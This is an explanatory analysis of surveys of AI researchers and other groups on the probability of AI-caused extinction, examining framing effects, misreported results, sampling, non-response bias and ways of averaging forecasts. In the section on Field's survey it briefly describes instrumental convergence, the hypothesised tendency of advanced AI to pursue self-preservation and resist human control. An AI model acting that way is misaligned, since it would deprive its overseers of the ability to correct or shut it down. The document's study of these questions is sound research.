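The other effect comes from how respondents state a date. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI would reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that HLMI would exist by then. A consistent person would produce the same curve of probability over time either way. In 2023, the group that received probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the group that received periods reached it after 34. The organisers don't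 know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2047 forecast is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

In a third method of estimating a date, respondents judged how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI in the combined forecast and 93 for full automation. This is some reason to regard the full-automation date as the outlier, although the method ignores any acceleration in progress and applies to one area of AI at a time.

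Framing affects comparisons between waves much less than it affects the dates themselves. Even the question format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years in 2023, compared with a combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates was real. Some wording changes also make little difference. When the organisers added an example about reducing bias to the definition of AI safety research shown to some respondents, their answers on how much society should prioritise this research did not differ noticeably from those of respondents who saw the old definition.

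These effects matter for the extinction questions because they suggest how steady respondents' judgements are. Someone whose estimated time to HLMI doubles with the answer format probably doesn't have a precise probability of human extinction in mind either. The organisers have not tried different formats on the extinction questions, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute, because they differ in other ways too. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience of an event at Harvard University an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. They added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" and had people choose a range instead of writing a number. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The researchers list the new wording and the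 ranges among the likely causes of the difference from ESPAI, along with the self-selected audience and the two or more years of AI progress between the surveys. How much of the difference is due to the question is unknown.

### The "1 in X" experiment

The format of a question can greatly change the answers, as an experiment published in 2023 by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) showed. The participants were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers. When they gave the probability of human extinction from AI as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they filled in the blank in "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of about 750,000.

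The experimenters changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. People asked for a percentage may answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole-number percentage above zero is already 1 in 100. In the "1 in X" format, 1 in 10 million is as easy to type as 1 in 10. The examples may also have suggested a range of answers. One was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a person who thinks AI extinction is much more far-fetched than that will pick a much bigger X. The median answer was one-fiftieth of the probability given for death by lightning.

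Researchers' median answer to ESPAI's general question was 5%, and the median among members of the public with no special knowledge of AI was the same. The two groups may agree, but the match is worrying for ESPAI because 5% may just be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. In that case, a researcher who wrote 5% might have been equally willing to write 1 in a million on a different form.

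Grace gives several replies in the AI Impacts FAQ. The simplest is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This rules out the idea that people are just rounding up. It is a weaker reply to the idea that they have no definite number in mind until they have to enter one, and the participants in the experiment who wrote 5% cannot have been rounding up from 1 in 15 million either.

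She also points out that many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while the ones near 5% were confused attempts to express something minuscule. This is a better argument, and the mean depends less than the median on whether the low answers are sincere. On each direct question in 2023, at most 59% of respondents answered below 10%, so those answers contributed less than 5.9 points to the mean. If all of them really meant zero and the higher answers were sincere, the mean on the general question would still be above 10%. The median, which looks like the more cautious figure, would fall to zero because more than half of the answers to that question were below 10%.

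Grace also replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen an effect this large only once, and that even if it is real, the tiny numbers needn't be more reliable than the ordinary ones. She is right about the second point. The lightning example may have lowered the answers as much as the percentage format raised them, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer 1 in 15 million as an estimate. But the objection doesn't depend on which number is correct, because if a change of format can move a group's median by a factor of 750,000, neither median is strong evidence of what the group believes.

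Her last argument is that if people would settle on the low numbers after reflection, those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines ought to give lower probabilities. In ESPAI they give similar or slightly higher ones. This is some evidence for her view, but people who are already worried are also more likely to think about the topic, and thinking about AI doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with lightning.

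Grace and colleagues suggest that their respondents' expertise and quantitative training might shrink the effect. That is plausible, since machine learning researchers work with small probabilities all the time. The organisers could easily test this by asking a few hundred randomly chosen respondents to answer in the "1 in X" format, half with examples and half without, and everyone else to answer in percentages.

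### When a report answers a different question

Survey results can also be misreported. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Sarma and colleagues list among the major expert surveys in the field. In its first survey, in 2025, panelists read three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. FRI first reported this as experts giving a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer.

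Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist would answer 30% whether they were nearly certain that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario or thought this only slightly more likely than not. The share and the probability are equal if the panel is sure to be unanimous in 2030 and the respondent reports the average of the possible shares. For example, a respondent who saw a 51% chance that everyone would choose the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that no one would, would answer 51%. But real panels are rarely unanimous, and this respondent could just as sensibly have answered 100%, the most likely share.

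The critics also noted that the report had dropped the words "best match". A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to choose it. That scenario was fairly ambitious, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

One of the report's authors defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively settle which of three long descriptions came true, and that using the panel's later verdict as the standard also let FRI reward accurate answers. The same author accepted that the summary needed the "best match" qualifier. By early December, FRI had gone further and rewritten the result as a prediction about what panelists will say. FRI is a careful organisation and its correction was prompt and complete, but for several weeks it had published a probability that its experts never gave.

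### The complaint about framing and funding

Some researchers ESPAI invited think its questions are slanted. After the 2023 results made headlines, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected in particular to those that had respondents assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher expects.

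His point about the assumption is fair for the five-way question, and anyone who quotes that question's result should mention the assumption. But it doesn't explain the survey's alarming numbers, because the three direct questions don't include the assumption and produced higher means.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Specifying a mechanism would make it clearer what respondents were judging, but it might not lower their estimates, since the only one of the three direct questions that names a cause, loss of control, got the highest estimates.

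Critics object that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. The movement aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, said that some people in AI resent its influence on the field's agenda. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think" and that she had written a leading piece on the arguments against extinction from AI. In the later FAQ, she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. She also says that much of the money goes to respondents to get more of them to answer, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000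 on reducing one bias only to introduce another on purpose.

That is a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, for which the critics offer no evidence. But if money for surveys on existential risk is easy to find, there will be more of them, with more questions about extinction than researchers would have chosen themselves. Grace's answer was only that existential risk should have "at least one survey". The questionnaire is public, so readers can judge its wording without knowing who paid for it, and the answers show its problems whatever the organisers' motives.

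Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and they did not have to justify their predictions. This is his most serious objection, and it would apply however well the survey was worded and whoever funded it. A researcher can answer the question about the end of humanity in a few seconds, and the published mean gives that answer the same weight as one that took years of thought.

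## Who is asked and who answers

ESPAI's figures come from a narrower group than the "AI experts" to whom press reports attribute them. The organisers decide whose knowledge is relevant, write to the people who fit a practical rule, and hear back from a minority of them. Each step can shift the average, and care at one step doesn't make up for a fault at another, so even if everyone on a badly chosen list replied, the survey would still report the opinions of the wrong people.

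### Which knowledge the forecast needs

A forecast of existential catastrophe from AI combines several judgements. Machine learning researchers know most about how capable AI systems will become, while AI safety researchers study whether developers will be able to control them. The forecast also depends on how companies and governments behave, for example whether they stop when a system misbehaves or carry on for fear of a rival. Economists, historians and specialists in international politics know more about that than most programmers do. Turning these judgements into a probability is a separate skill, which superforecasters, people chosen for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have. They generally put the risk lower than AI specialists do.

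Nobody is an expert in all of these. ESPAI's respondents qualify through their AI research, and many are fairly new even to that. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines how much such people know about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those he emailed had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS. He added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Participants rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the two lowest ratings, meaning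 they had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | All participants | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
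| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which a computer learns from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
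| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

The row on instrumental convergence is the important one, because the idea is central to many arguments that advanced AI would resist human control. Only 21% of respondents said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it.) The share among machine learning researchers as a whole may be even lower, since people interested in safety were probably more likely to take part.

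The result may overstate participants' ignorance, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. Of the participants, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Also, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic term in their own field's theory.

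Field also found that the participants least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned, and he suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group had about 25 members at most, so the 15% is only three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was –0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field calculated this correlation over all participants, including the safety researchers, who know the terms and whose job is to worry about these risks. They alone could have produced much of the correlation.

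His survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and rated the same statements before and after. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if sceptics had simply never encountered the arguments, one might have expected a clearer effect.

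Safety specialists suspect that people who aren't worried about AI haven't read the arguments, but most AI researchers suspect that the worry comes from misunderstanding the technology. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks result from misunderstandings of AI research, and 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely". Both suspicions may be partly right, since Field's most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Survey results can't show which group is better placed to judge, but organisers have to take a position on that before they invite anyone.

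### Who is on the list

ESPAI invites recent authors from six AI venues rather than picking experts by reputation. Anyone can check this rule, and it gives the organisers no opportunity to favour people who share their views.

The sample also leaves people out, most importantly those who build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the organisers say that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 wave because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The gap is serious because employees of those companies see new systems months before anyone else, and it grows as the companies become more secretive.

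It is hard to say whether including them would raise or lower the average. In 2023, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among respondents from both industry and academia, but industry includes thousands of firms that are nowhere near the frontier. According to Portfolio, the leaders of the top laboratories expect far more progress than the median expert on FRI's panel does, but someone can expect both rapid progress and a good outcome.

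Interviews with staff at AI companies don't fill the gap. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and has published 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But according to Smartmania, Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Colleagues who think the whole topic is silly had little reason to take part.

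The list also omits nearly everyone outside AI research. An economist who studies arms races, a civil servant who writes AI regulations, or an engineer who builds AI products but writes no papers has no reason to publish at NeurIPS. A survey of AI researchers can reasonably exclude these groups, but treating its result as the view of the people best informed about catastrophe is a problem, because the missing groups have much of the relevant knowledge.

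Any list of specialists also reflects why people chose the speciality. Few people spend a career on a danger they consider imaginary, so a list of safety researchers will lean towards high estimates. A list of AI researchers may lean towards low ones, because someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might prefer not to help build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career choice as a possible reason why researchers' estimates are too low.

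### What other groups answered

Two surveys from early 2026 show how much the results can depend on who is asked. In February, organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who allowed publication of their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They were mostly people who work on existential risk and AI safety. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

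The other survey polled an audience at Harvard University, whose mean was 50.5% before the event. These people had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave a 13-minute talk, then answered a moderator's objections and the audience's questions. By the end, the mean had risen to 56.9%.

| Group | How people came to be in it | What they judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
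|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Published at one of six AI venues and replied to an email | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Work on existential risk, and agreed to share their answers | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the event, March 2026 | Came to a public event about AI and extinction | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

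The questions differ, so the gaps between the rows don't depend only on who answered. Several groups can be compared more directly because they were asked, in exactly the same words, about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Some of the difference may be due to timing, but a general rise in worry can't explain all of it, because the undergraduates answered a year after the voters and agreed much less often.

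The Harvard study also shows that a high response rate doesn't guarantee a good sample. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 (72%) answered the first questionnaire, a rate several times ESPAI's. Even if all 180 had answered, the results would have described only the kind of people who attend talks about the end of the world.

### Who replied

Most people invited to take part in ESPAI don't respond. In 2023, 15% of those with working addresses responded. In 2024, about 10% of everyone contacted did, compared with 14% for 2023 on the same basis. With 85–90% of people not responding, non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who don't, could be large. Critics suspect that researchers who fear AI were more willing to fill in a survey about its future.

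Grace and colleagues note that such response rates are normal. They cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. This shows the organisers did a competent job, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

To reduce bias, the organisers paid respondents $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, announced it beforehand and sent at least four reminders. These measures should bring in people who have no strong feelings about the subject. The invitation was vague but still offered some clues to the subject, because it linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations. In 2022 the organisers tried different logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its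 warnings about AI. According to AI Impacts, the combinations they tried all got similar response rates.

In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. It also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they disliked the topic, many others would have left when they discovered it. That argument is weaker, because someone who has already started and expects $50 at the end has a good reason to finish a survey they find silly, whereas someone who ignores the email gives up only the prospect of the money. Also, about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, although most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up.

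The best evidence in the survey's favour comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have answered the survey out of concern about the subject. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, while the median for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", which AI Impacts takes as a rough ceiling on the share who belong to the AI safety community, so committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

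This evidence does less to rule out bias in the other direction. A researcher who thinks the subject is nonsense will also have thought little about it, and may delete the email for that reason. Some critics do stay away. Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined to take part because of the questions' perspective. In 2024 the organisers gave people a link for explaining why they had not taken part. Only twelve people used it, and two cited reasons connected with their opinions, such as disliking attention to long-term risks. That could mean that such objectors make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, and twelve people are far too few to support an estimate. If objectors did make up 10% of non-respondents and would all have put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, then 46% of all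 those invited would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with 51% of the 2024 respondents.

Grace and colleagues also checked whether respondents resembled the other people invited, by looking up public information such as gender, region and number of citations for random samples of 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people from Asia 84%. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 9% of people in industry and 13% of people from Asia responded. Grace and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that "most groups responded at similar rates", which understates these differences.

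Uneven response rates by gender and region probably had little effect on the results. Women who answered gave less probability to extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten people on the list were women, so giving them full weight would hardly change the average. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Because they were less likely to respond, a representative sample would have been slightly more worried.

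Most of the other traits had little connection with opinion, which is reassuring, but these checks cover only traits that can be looked up online. The difference that matters is whether non-respondents hold different views about extinction, and the checks can't measure that.

### How far non-response could move the result

The 2024 wave shows how large the bias could be. In that wave, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose 10% of those invited answered. The respondents who gave such an estimate would then make up about 5% of everyone invited. If none of the people who didn't reply shared their view, the true share would be about 5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 95%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey establishes only that the share lies between those limits.

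Neither extreme is believable, so the useful question is how much more readily concerned people answered. Let *k* be their response rate divided by everyone else's, *s* the concerned share among respondents, and *p* the share on the whole list. Respondents then contain *kp* concerned people for every 1 – *p* others, which gives

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 – *p*), and therefore *p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 – *s*)).

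If concerned researchers were twice as likely to answer (*k* = 2), the true share would be 0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49), or about 34%. If the gap in response rates was as large as the one between industry and the average in 2023, *k* would be about 1.6 and the share 39%. If concerned researchers were instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they found the subject distressing, the true share would be 68%.

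The true share could be as low as 10% only if concerned people answered about nine times as readily as the rest, with about 51% of them replying compared with 5% of everyone else. That difference is very hard to believe when the invitation doesn't mention risk. The finding that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore fairly safe, even with a 10% response rate.

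The medians are more sensitive to who replies. The 2024 median is 10%, and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If concerned people were just 5% more likely to reply than others, the median among everyone invited would be below 10%. The 5% median from 2023 is a little less sensitive. On the five-way question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The share among everyone invited would be only half if people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, which is a smaller gap than the one the organisers found between industry and the average. Answers from people who had thought little about the subject give some protection against this bias, but only if indifferent people were as likely to reply as mildly worried ones.

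Comparisons between survey waves have the same weakness. The share of concerned respondents rose from between 44% and 48% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, while the response rate fell. This rise could have appeared without anyone changing their mind if concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to that of other researchers, had grown by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. There is no evidence that this happened, but a shift of that size would be very hard to detect.

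### Why more answers would not help

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. This seems to be an error, since the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. In any case, a larger number of answers reduces the standard error but not non-response bias.

A short formula shows why. Let *f* be the fraction of the list who answer, *s* the standard deviation of opinion across the whole list, and *ρ* (rho) the correlation between having a higher estimate and replying. The gap between the respondents' mean and the mean of everyone invited is then exactly

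*ρ* × *s* × √((1 – *f*) / *f*).

The error that nonresponse adds to the survey mean is the correlation between opinion and answering, multiplied by the standard deviation of opinion and by the square root of the ratio of nonrespondents to respondents. It does not depend on the number of answers. With a 10% response rate, the square root is 3. If opinion on the list is as spread out as it was among the 2023 respondents (a standard deviation of 23 percentage points), a correlation of only 0.05 moves the mean by about 3.5 points, while the standard error of a truly random sample of 1,489 people would be 0.6 points. If concerned people answered twice as readily as others, the correlation would still be just 0.12.

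Sending ten times as many invitations would not reduce this error if the response rate stayed the same. The standard error would fall by about two thirds, so the published mean would look more precise without being more accurate.

A higher response rate from a smaller sample would be more useful. AI Impacts concedes that its organisers could pay some respondents much more than $50 and measure the effect. Suppose they wrote to 500 randomly chosen researchers and got 300 answers. The square root in the formula would fall from 3 to 0.8, so the same correlation of 0.05 would move the mean by less than one point. The standard error would rise to about 1.3 points, but the reduction in bias would be worth it. The roughly $100,000 already spent on payments would cover over $300 for each of the 300 respondents. If they gave much the same answers as the respondents in the main survey, there would be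 much less reason to suspect that worried researchers are over-represented.

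## How many answers become one number

Even if every researcher on the list replied, the organisers would still have to reduce thousands of different percentages to one headline figure. ESPAI gives every answer equal weight. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents disagree too widely for many of them to be close to the truth. They add that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, and cite James Surowiecki, who popularised the idea that crowds can be wiser than their members. Whether this holds for forecasts of extinction depends on why the individual answers are wrong.

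### Why averaging helps

Part of the case for averaging is a theorem that holds for any set of answers. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the answers and *m* their mean. Let *t* be the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(*m* – *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* – *t*)² – average of (*xᵢ* – *m*)².

The squared error of the average answer *m* equals the average squared error of the individual answers *xᵢ* minus the variance of those answers. To see why, let *t* be the true value, so that each person's error *xᵢ* – *t* equals (*xᵢ* – *m*) + (*m* – *t*). Squaring this and averaging over everyone eliminates the cross term 2(*xᵢ* – *m*)(*m* – *t*), because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the result.

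The mean's squared error equals the respondents' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. It is therefore never larger than that average, and the gap widens as respondents disagree more. On ESPAI's general question in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points. If no catastrophe ever happens, the mean's squared error will be 0.026, compared with an average of 0.079 for the respondents. If one does happen, the figures will be 0.70 and 0.76. The difference in both cases is the variance, about 0.053.

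This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the mean's error with the respondents' average error, not with a typical respondent's. If there is no catastrophe, more than half of the respondents will have been more accurate than the mean, because they answered below 16.2%. The median of 5% will also have been more accurate, with a squared error of 0.0025. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the mean to the median, and it doesn't show that either is near the truth.

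Practical evidence also supports simple averaging. Robert Clemen reviewed about two hundred studies of combined forecasts in 1989 and concluded that combining substantially improves accuracy and that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones. Later researchers kept finding the same thing, and economists call it the forecast combination puzzle. Xiaoqian Wang, Rob Hyndman and colleagues were still discussing it in 2023, in a review of over fifty years of work. The usual explanation is that unequal weights have to be estimated from past performance. When the record is short, the estimates are so noisy that the weighted forecast can be less accurate than a simple average.

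Most of this evidence is about quantities such as inflation or sales, where forecasters soon learn how wrong they were. For extinction there is no record from which to estimate weights, so ESPAI's equal weights are a default and not the winner of a test. (Weights based on how people perform on other questions are a separate possibility.)

### Errors that respondents share

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose each answer differs from the probability that the evidence really supports by an error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *n* errors has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* – 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the typical error of the average:

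*s* × √(*r* + (1 – *r*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term under the root approaches zero but the first stays the same. In the 2024 wave, 1,489 people answered the direct questions. With that *n*, *s* = 20 points and *r* = 0.3, the typical error is about 11 points, compared with 0.5 points if the errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average, 10 people | 100 people | 1,489 people | Number of independent people as good as 1,489 |
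|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 points | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 1,489 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points | 94 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 points | 6.6 points | 6.3 points | 10 |
| 0.3 | 12.2 points | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 3 |

If the errors of nearly 1,500 respondents have a correlation of even 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, the error of their average is four times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as accurate as that of three independent respondents. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would do better than that, so a survey can gain more from including people with different backgrounds than from adding more people of the same kind.

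Nobody has measured *r* for ESPAI's extinction questions, and 0.3 is an assumption to show the size of the effect. The survey's own data can't be used to estimate *r*, because the spread of answers would be the same if everyone were 10 points too high. The standard error of about 0.6 points on the 2023 general question therefore measures how precisely the sample's mean estimates the mean answer of similar researchers, not how accurate those answers are.

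The correlation is probably well above zero, because machine learning researchers take similar courses, read the same papers and publish at the same few conferences. When a product like ChatGPT comes out, they all see it in the same week. ESPAI's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is hard to explain if each researcher was working from private evidence. Researchers also lack the same information, since none of them has seen a machine that can do every task or what happens after people build one.

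The questions about dates directly show shared error. In 2023, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats. Their combined answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in one format and 34 years away in the other. At most one of those figures can be right, so at least one large group must have erred in the same direction. Adding more respondents to that group would not have corrected the error. Averaging the two figures helps if the truth lies between them, but may not otherwise.

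*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* averages five runs of each of 241 models. Averaging five runs reduces the randomness in a single model's replies, but it can't remove an error that all 241 models learned from the same text. Shared errors are less of a problem in a survey of people, because their experiences and opinions don't all come from the same reading.

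In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that such wide disagreement counts against the respondents as individual forecasters but leaves open how good their combined judgement is. Grace is right, so the disagreement is no argument for or against the survey. Averaging thousands of answers removes the errors that show up as disagreement but leaves the errors that respondents share, which nobody can see in the answers.

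### Three ways to average

Besides the arithmetic mean (which statisticians also call a linear pool) and the median, there is a third common way to reduce a list of probabilities to one, the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 – *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root,

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

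and converts back to a probability with *O* / (1 + *O*).

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5, which multiply to about 0.0000002. The fifth root is 0.0457, which corresponds to a probability of 4.4%. The table shows what happens when one of the five changes their answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
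|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer changes to 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Lowest answer changes to 0% | 17.2% | 5% | 0% |
| Highest answer changes to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

If the least worried of five people lowers their estimate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean falls by only about 0.02 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds falls by about three quarters, because it depends on ratios. The median is not affected by the changes at the bottom or the top.

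The same arithmetic explains why ESPAI's mean is usually two to three times its median. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. On the general question in 2023, half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. At least 13.7 points, or 85% of the total, came from the more worried half, whose average was at least 27%. The gap narrowed in Portfolio's figures for 2024, mainly because the median jumped.

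The median describes the typical researcher, and a journalist who quotes the mean as the typical view makes the profession sound more worried than most of its members are. The mean is the right number for someone who plans to pick a respondent at random and believe that person's answer. It is higher than the median because some respondents gave high answers, such as 60%.

When a question has several possible answers, the mean has the advantage of keeping the total probability at 100%. ESPAI's five-way question requires each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, so the means of the five outcomes do too, but the medians may not. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The median for every event is 25%, for a total of 75%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example against the geometric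 mean of odds, which gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

### How ESPAI combines dates

To forecast when HLMI will arrive, ESPAI's organisers fit a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. The resulting curve gives the probability that HLMI will exist by any given year. The organisers then take the arithmetic mean of everyone's curves year by year, and the headline forecast is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

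The curves are necessary because a few extreme answers can distort an average of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, in which respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers and nobody could offset them by answering less than zero. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because someone who thinks HLMI will never come counts as 0%, which can't lower the average by more than one respondent's share.

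If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance to an event in a given century, the averaged curve can't go much above 75% during that century, even if everyone else is certain. This is why the averaged curve for the automation of all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. For dates around 2080 to 2100, the individual curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average in the middle represents hardly anyone's opinion.

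A two-parameter gamma curve can't pass through three arbitrary points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The organisers' method minimises squared differences in probability, so it treats a 5-point miss near 50% and a 5-point miss near 99% as equally bad, although the second can turn serious doubt into virtual certainty. However, the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

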